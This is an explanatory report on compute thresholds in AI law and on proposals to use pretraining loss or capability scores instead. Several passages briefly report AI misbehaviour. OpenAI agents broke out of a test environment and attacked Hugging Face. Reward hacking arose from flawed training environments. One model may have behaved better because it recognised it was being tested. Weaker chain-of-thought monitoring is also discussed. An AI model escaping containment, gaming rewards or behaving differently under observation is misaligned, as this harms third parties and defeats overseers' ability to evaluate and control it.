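Some laws apply to an AI model only if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. The developer may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below the threshold in California's law, including some that had advanced the state of the art.

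### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is the best available first filter for identifying which models need a regulator's attention before release. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before anyone can test the finished model or count its users. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it malfunctions. A developer could escape the rules by training with less compute, but would usually get a weaker model.

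Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold exempts small companies. A large run is also hard to hide from the company that rents out the chips. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak 16-bit speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 50,000 of these chips almost 11 weeks at full speed, or about six months at a realistic 40% utilisation.

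### What the main rules say

| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | integer or floating-point operations used in training | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | cumulative training compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | in force; duties began in August 2025 |
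| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | close to California's rule after amendments | signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it. The Commission can also change the figure without a new law. California's threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so the law doesn't cover models below it, however capable. From 2027 a state department must review the definition every year, but only the legislature can change it.

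California also has a revenue test. Every frontier model developer has some duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed used the cost of compute as well as the amount. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

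Illinois has since passed a law of the same kind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. No general federal compute threshold has replaced the one in the revoked order. The main proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, had not become law by early December 2026.

### How a model can move in or out of scope

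A change in the counting rule can move a model across a threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that regulators should count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and other companies fine-tune the same model too often to keep remeasuring it. A year later, in the study by Erben and colleagues, Heim and his co-authors counted both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model is below 10²⁶ under the 2024 advice but above it, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, under California's wording.

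Most rules don't mention some of the activities that use compute. Epoch AI gives the example of reward models, which developers train to grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If a regulator counted the compute that goes into reward models, the totals for many recent models would rise.

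A new model can also fall below the threshold because training has become more efficient. If a developer needed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one model and then halved the requirement, it could train an equally capable one with 10²⁶, which is not "more than" 10²⁶. Developers do sometimes use less compute for a newer model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that continuing the trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, partly because chips were scarce and partly because it had found ways to improve a model with less compute.

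If a developer stops publishing its compute figures, its legal duties stay the same, but outsiders can no longer check whether it is meeting them. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, and secrecy is now normal among the leading companies. California's SB 53 does not require developers to publish the figure, so outsiders depend on estimates. Even Epoch AI's most reliable estimates may be off by a factor of three. A model Epoch estimates at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have used anywhere from about 0.7 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶, so nobody outside the company would know whether the law covers it.

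### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, McCandlish also clarified that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

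The disclosure gives an upper limit for most of the models but does not say which ones. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates for several Claude models, pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowered an estimate for the Opus 4 series. The table applies the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token to the old and new guesses.

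| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.73 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

These models are well above California's threshold under the first estimate but below it under the second. Neither input changed drastically, but a smaller model also needs fewer tokens at a given ratio of tokens to parameters, so together the changes cut the compute estimate by a factor of about four. Nesov's new figures are still guesses, chosen to fit the limit Anthropic gave.

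Any analysis that used the old estimates now needs checking. A trend line through the Claude models would be too high at its recent end, and a study of training methods would underestimate Anthropic's efficiency. If Anthropic got the same performance from a quarter of the compute, its methods were four times as efficient as the study implied. Analysts can't substitute correct figures, because Anthropic has not published any for individual models. Until it does, they could run their calculations twice, once with the old estimates and once with every 2026 Claude model capped at 10²⁶, and see whether their conclusions change.

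The disclosure also affects plans for international agreements such as Plan A, which would let developers share new training methods because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN worried that if frontier models take less compute than people thought, clusters too small to monitor could soon be enough for dangerous uses. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and this year's new methods cut the requirement to a third, a rival would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. That would at least postpone the problem, but another improvement of the same size would lower the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

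### What SB 53 misses

A Claude model below 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model under SB 53, so the law doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If any of its other models exceeds the threshold, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer and has to follow its safety framework for that model. It may apply the framework to its models below the threshold, but the law doesn't require it to.

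McCandlish said Anthropic had always regarded 10²⁶ as a starting point and had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If that is right, the current threshold favours efficient developers, since the law may not cover their models even when they are as capable as a rival's. At 10²⁵, California's threshold would also match the EU's, although California and the EU would still count some activities differently.

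As an example of the gap, McCandlish cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. McCandlish said SB 53 did not cover the incident because of its compute threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The state may have meant the law's definition of a reportable incident rather than its compute threshold. Under that definition, a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury. A lower compute threshold might therefore have brought the model under the law without requiring the attack to be reported.

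### How many models each threshold would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore only about double the number of models in scope, and a revenue test would exempt many smaller companies. Anthropic's proposal would thus be less of a burden than a tenfold cut suggests.

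The forecast of how many models would exceed each threshold was published 20 months before the disclosure, when analysts were relying on compute estimates that now look too high for Claude. Correcting those estimates would put some models below 10²⁶, but most would probably stay above 10²⁵. The forecast for 10²⁵ should therefore be more reliable than the one for 10²⁶.

Kumar and Manning also expected the number of new models above a fixed threshold to rise every year. In their comparison, a relative threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator with a fixed staff might prefer that, but it would need to know the size of the largest run, which the developer probably keeps secret. If the regulator thought that run took 10²⁷ FLOP when it took 3 × 10²⁶, it would set the threshold at 10²⁶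 instead of 3 × 10²⁵ and miss every model in between. A relative threshold can also stop covering a dangerous model just because someone has trained a much larger one.

### Is compute still a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, not to decide how dangerous those models are. Tests of a model's abilities then determine what its developer must do. Some models above the threshold will turn out to be harmless, though their developers will still have to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a worse error, because that model may go unexamined.

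*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws built around pretraining scale would weaken as developers turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which isn't counted as training compute. Epoch AI adds that tools can also improve performance without extra training, and that OpenAI's o3 did much better when it could use them. Epoch AI still defends compute as a way to choose which models to examine, because the most capable models should usually be among those with the most training compute.

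The December disclosure counts against that defence for a threshold of 10²⁶, since some of the models that advanced the frontier were below that threshold. It counts much less against a threshold of 10²⁵. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, which is roughly what Nesov guesses happened in 2026, a tenfold cut in the threshold would make up for about two years of progress before legislators had to cut it again.

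A threshold may need revising for reasons other than efficiency, and Heim and Koessler give three for raising it. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are safe, cheaper chips may bring universities and small companies into scope, and society may get better at defending itself against misuse. A law that adjusted its threshold automatically for efficiency wouldn't account for these changes, so a regular review by people who can raise or lower the figure is better.

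Other proposals would supplement compute or replace it:

- Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. Neither is available early enough to be the first filter.
- Watson, in *Beyond Compute*, proposes a weighted framework that includes factors such as a model's software tools and groups of agents working together. It would need weights that everyone accepts, and as with a composite index, a change in the weights could move a model in or out of scope without any change in the model.
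- Epoch AI suggests regulating particular uses of AI, or whole companies. A company-level rule avoids deciding which compute belongs to which model, though it still needs a test for which companies to include.

The last option fits SB 53, which already ties some duties to a developer's revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's system for years.

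### Defining "capabilities activities"

Some recent proposals would limit how a company uses its compute as a whole, rather than set duties for each large model. Their aim is pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Anyone who sets such a limit has to decide which work counts towards it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. In its example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and development and 2% on customer requests that it later uses for training. Pacing cuts this combined share from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. A text version with the same title (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay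 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

Dean and Larsen's definition is deliberately broad and covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A company that now reports such work as safety research would have to reclassify it as capabilities work, so its published safety share could fall even if its staff kept doing the same work.

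Also on 17 November, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should persist even if companies relabel their work to avoid the restrictions, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job. Counting everything a company does would meet all three requirements but would also limit safety research and public access to models, so Westover and Sheffield exempt some safety work and product development. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also propose dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if auditors find them too hard to apply.

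This approach also depends on a conversion rule, because companies use several kinds of chip. Dean and Larsen would convert all compute to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose a company uses 100 new chips for capabilities research and 200 H100s to serve customers. If each new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 50% of the compute. If it counts as three, research takes 60%. The proposal sensibly requires companies to publish these ratios, so that readers can tell whether research's share changed because of a new ratio or because the company used its chips differently.

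California may soon need a definition like this. In November a state report recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could also cap the compute a company uses for AI research done by AI. These recommendations are not binding, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December.

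### Effective compute in company policies

AI companies have used compute as a trigger for testing in their own safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had risen fourfold, even during training. Effective compute adjusts raw FLOP for better methods. If a developer doubles the FLOP and a new method makes each one twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold. In their early policies, OpenAI set the trigger at a twofold increase and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

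In principle this solves the efficiency problem of fixed thresholds, but only the developer can calculate the figure, because it requires experiments that compare old and new training methods at several scales. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the model was more capable than its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, but had not reached the fourfold trigger for the full set of tests. Anthropic did not publish the raw or effective compute of either model, so outsiders could not check whether the new model had reached the trigger. Anthropic ran safety tests on it anyway.

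The measure also didn't account well for improvements made after pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a developer could pass a fourfold trigger with very little extra FLOP. Anthropic's three-month rule was meant to catch such changes. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a trigger based on six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, and kept the fourfold rule.

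Anthropic's policy now relies more on what its models can do. One of its thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold.

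Outsiders still can't fully check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR saw internal data but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. This is a clear improvement on the old trigger because someone outside the company has now examined the data, but readers who disagree with METR's estimate can't redo the calculation.

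### How US export controls changed their unit

US officials have faced similar problems with computer exports for decades. Their rules limit the speed of exported computers and chips, not the computation used to train a model, but the legal unit for measuring that speed has also gone out of date more than once.

In the 1990s, export limits on computers were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula adjusted each operation for its length, so a 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one. Ordinary computers soon became as fast as earlier supercomputers, so the limit for countries such as China and Russia rose from 2,000 or 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, depending on the buyer, to 190,000 by 2002. Even with the higher limit, the formula did not separate specialised supercomputers from ordinary hardware well. Buyers could also connect many computers below the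 limit into a powerful cluster.

In 2006 the Commerce Department switched to weighted teraflops, which count trillions of operations per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a design common in specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. A vector machine that performed one trillion such operations a second would therefore rate 0.9, above the initial limit of 0.75, while a non-vector machine of the same speed would rate only 0.3. No single factor could have converted an old limit into a new one, because the change was meant to treat the designs differently.

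The new unit, weighted teraflops, worked badly for AI chips because developers train models mostly with numbers shorter than 64 bits. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but only 9.7 trillion ordinary 64-bit ones, so the unit ignored almost all of the speed that matters for AI. In October 2022 officials added a separate limit for AI chips, based on a measure they later named total processing performance. This is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the operations in bits. For the A100 this gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Weighted teraflops remain in use for other high-performance computers.

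At first the AI limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with a version of the A100 that had the same processing speed but a slower connection. In 2023 officials removed the connection condition and added a test of performance per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not avoid the limit by combining many smaller chips. Total processing performance does not include memory speed, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for some chips below the limit because of their memory and connection speeds.

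## Choosing a replacement measure: the dispute over pretraining loss

Training compute now has much the same problem that weighted teraflops had. Regulators can still count it, but they can no longer use it to identify all the models they want to find, because developers can reach the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead, which is a model's average error in predicting text before reinforcement learning. Developers would use it to compare models and set limits on further development. On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit.

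A replacement measure has to meet four demands:

- It should track what people care about. For a limit on AI development, that is mainly what a model can do, or could do after a little more training.
- It should be comparable between developers.
- It should resist gaming, so that a developer can't move the number without a matching change in what its model can do.
- Someone other than the developer should be able to check it.

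LIBOR failed the last two, since few real trades backed the rates that banks submitted.

### How pretraining loss works

In pretraining, a model learns to give a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure loss, the developer runs the model on held-out text, which it has kept out of the training data, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that really did come next. Log-perplexity, another name for loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

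log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its log-perplexity is (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609) / 3, or about 0.80. The unit is the nat because the calculation uses natural logarithms. Lower is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 0.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the article in which Pachocki made the proposal, gives loss values measured on part of OpenAI's internal codebase and links them to abilities. The second column shows each value as the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI reports loss in nats per token.

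| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | recent models | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | the model OpenAI set to work on open mathematics problems | a run of groundbreaking results |
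| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | none yet | unknown, but probably another large step |

Pachocki favors loss mainly because it remains a useful measure as models improve. The benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were mostly saturated by GPT-4, while loss has kept falling and new abilities have kept appearing as it fell. Loss also has an advantage over FLOP, because a more efficient training method lowers the FLOP needed to train an equally good base model (the model as it stands after pretraining) but not that model's loss. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

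Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a given limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki proposed basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", not on loss alone. He named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

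### What a given loss can predict

OpenAI matched the abilities in the table to loss values after the fact. Pachocki says nobody knew beforehand that the abilities would appear at those values, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point. A loss of 0.69 may therefore be a sign that a new ability is likely, but it doesn't show whether to test for hacking, biology or something else. Mowshowitz also doubts that lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

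The difference between two loss values is also hard to interpret, because some of the text is unpredictable even in principle and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's text is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 removes about 19% of the error that a better model could still avoid. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes only about 7%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the lowest possible loss, so evenly spaced limits on loss would not mark equal steps in ability.

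### Comparing two developers

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two companies have models that predict a 4,400-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 990 nats. (An ordinary English letter takes up one byte.) Company A's tokenizer splits the text into 1,100 tokens, and Company B's splits it into 1,000 longer ones. Dividing the total loss by the bytes instead of the tokens removes the difference:

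bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts nats to bits. Judged by loss per token, Company B seems to be behind by 0.09, slightly more than the published gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the two companies' models are equally good.

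Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers but not between test texts. Code is usually more predictable than a novel, and a developer that trains mostly on code will do better on a test made of code. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test texts and training data, and that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

Microsoft avoided both problems because OpenAI let it run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test text, and MAI-2 already uses OpenAI's tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, described as close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real comparison between two developers, though the test text may have favoured OpenAI. If OpenAI trained its models on other parts of the same codebase, they would have learned its conventions, and 0.819 would understate how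 good Microsoft's model is in general. Suleyman called the access a special case and expects wider comparisons to need bits per byte and different test texts.

Without such an arrangement, Anthropic's figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Kaplan's article. These values are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't make Claude the better predictor. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves.

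### The bend in OpenAI's curve

The shape of OpenAI's curve is disputed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

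How much of this will last matters a great deal for any limit. 机器之心 puts OpenAI's unreleased November model at 0.732. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half. Developers might be able to negotiate a first limit in a year and a half, but probably not in two and a half months.

In a LessWrong comment (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), gw argues that the jump comes mostly from a backlog of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI similarly credits long-term research and investment in compute for most of the acceleration, and automation for a smaller part. If that is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. But Pachocki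 also reports that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and thinks it could produce a burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027.

The bend could also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. The small sample matters less if every model is tested on the same text, because an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. It would matter more if the text happened to suit the newer models, for example if some of it were code that OpenAI's recent models wrote, which they would predict easily. Microsoft's model also did well, which counts slightly against that explanation. Running the same 13 models on ordinary prose would be a much better check.

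A change of tokenizer may also distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, but with GPT-4o OpenAI moved to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. If the published values don't correct for this, GPT-4o and later models look worse relative to GPT-4 than they should, and the early part of the curve is too flat. Suppose the new tokens are 3% longer on OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal about 0.878 in the old tokens, and progress before 2026 would be roughly 0.030 a year instead of 0.022. The later rate would still be about five times as fast, so correcting an error of that size would make the bend in the curve smaller but not remove it.

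Anthropic's curve only partly supports a general acceleration. By the values 机器之心 lists, loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.023 a year from there to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Loss fell faster across Anthropic's unreleased models, from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, or 0.052 a year. That is nearly three times the early rate, but it is based on three models over three months.

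### Gains that loss does not record

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Using it as a limit is a problem because later reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing the base model's loss. Kaplan compared both companies' losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

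| Model | Loss (OpenAI's scale) | Loss (Anthropic's scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | – | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | – | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | – | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | – | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | – | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | – | 0.238 | 175.8 |
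| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | – | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the similar gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of the same kind. Opus 5.5 scores higher on AECI than the August internal model, even though Opus 5.5 has the higher loss.

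Large differences in loss go with large differences in ability. Every model in the table with a loss below 0.8 on OpenAI's scale, or below 0.25 on Anthropic's, scores more than 25 points above o3. But for long periods loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's curve although they are almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Loss alone would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall four to ten times faster without a matching acceleration in the ECI, according to 机器之心's report on METR's analysis.

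Pachocki had already listed this weakness, and the GPT-4.5 example has a reasonable answer. In Pachocki's account, pretraining creates abilities and later methods such as reinforcement learning draw them out. GPT-4.5 may have had more unused ability than o3, and the same reinforcement learning applied to GPT-4.5's base model might have produced a stronger model. If so, it makes sense to stop GPT-4.5 first. The disagreement is about whether a limit should apply to what a model can do today or to what its developer could turn it into within months. A regulator deciding on a release needs to know what the model can do today, while companies trying to slow frontier development have good reason to care about what it could become.

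According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low loss doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate. A model can get better at predicting text by learning common mistakes along with facts.

### How a developer could raise its loss

Benchmark gaming normally makes a model look better. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse, and Kaplan argues that this would be easy and cheap with loss. 机器之心 lists several ways:

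- changing how quickly the model's adjustments shrink near the end of pretraining, which affects the final loss
- adding other training goals beside predicting the next token
- using a different kind of training, such as text diffusion, which doesn't aim directly at next-token prediction
- letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data

Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. If two training methods produce equally good products, even a developer that does not intend to cheat has an obvious reason to choose the one that leaves it further from the limit.

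Customers notice a weak product but not a high pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising the loss. Kaplan therefore thinks a score such as the ECI is harder to lower, because the developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about the result, and an auditor could catch the lie.

This argument is convincing for released models but weaker for internal ones, which matter most if the worry is AI speeding up AI research. The developer of an unreleased model has no customers to disappoint, so it could test the model at a low reasoning setting or with a poor harness, report a modest score and go on using the model at full strength. An auditor would have to run the model to detect this.

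### Could a limit make training riskier?

If developers could not lower loss any further, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller base models. They could also move ordinary next-token training into the later stage, where a pretraining limit would not apply. Kaplan thinks the shift toward reinforcement learning would be dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with a task and a rule for rewarding success. If a rule is flawed, heavy training teaches the model to exploit the flaw, and the model may carry the habit of chasing scores into other work. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

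Kaplan's evidence that larger base models are safer comes from Anthropic's automated alignment audits. IT之家 reports misalignment scores, where lower is better, that fall steadily as the base model gets larger: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

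Even without that problem, four models from one company are a small sample, and they address only half of the claim. They suggest that a stronger base model behaves better after similar later training, but they don't show what happens when a developer makes up for a weaker base model with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears a limit would encourage.

OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to read. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan accepts these findings and adds Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. But he expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor, and considers unrestrained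 reinforcement learning the greater danger.

Neither company has published the experiment that would best decide this. A developer could train two models to about the same AECI score, one with a strong base model and light reinforcement learning and the other with a weak base model and heavy reinforcement learning, then compare how often each misbehaves and how often a monitor detects it. The result would also matter for compute limits, since a cap on pretraining FLOP creates the same incentive.

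### What Kaplan would use instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken later:

- a score for the finished model's abilities, such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee

Anthropic had already proposed in September that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how well they oversee its actions. Lorica plans to watch both in 2027 and thinks they deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Kaplan also supports a waiting period, which would require a company to wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research.

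Loss and the ECI complement each other because they are available at different times. A developer can track loss during pretraining and stop early, but can get an ECI score only once the model exists. Because it comes later, the ECI score includes the gains from reinforcement learning.

The ECI also has a comparability problem. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 on AECI, more than seven points above its public ECI score, while o3's two scores differ by only about two points, so a limit of 170 would mean different things on the two scales. Even within AECI, Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, which may explain part of Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

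AECI is also hard to check from outside. According to a reference page on Epoch AI, most of the hundreds of benchmarks behind it are internal to Anthropic. OpenAI's pretraining loss is no easier to verify, because it depends on private code. Both companies have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test models before release. These evaluators would also need more freedom to publish than METR had in its October assessment, from which Anthropic redacted key evidence to keep it from competitors.

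A loss figure reveals less than that kind of evidence, and both companies have now published theirs voluntarily. Embedded evaluators could make the figures comparable by running each company's base models on the same secret text and publishing the results in bits per byte. OpenAI would not have to share its codebase with Anthropic, and neither company would have to change its tokenizer.

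## Checking safety claims when the test behind them changes

Developers already make safety claims about their major models, with or without an agreed limit on loss or compute. They usually publish them in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards, or in a separate risk report. The table lists four common claims and shows how a change in the test can undermine each.

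| Claim | After a revision | At saturation | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
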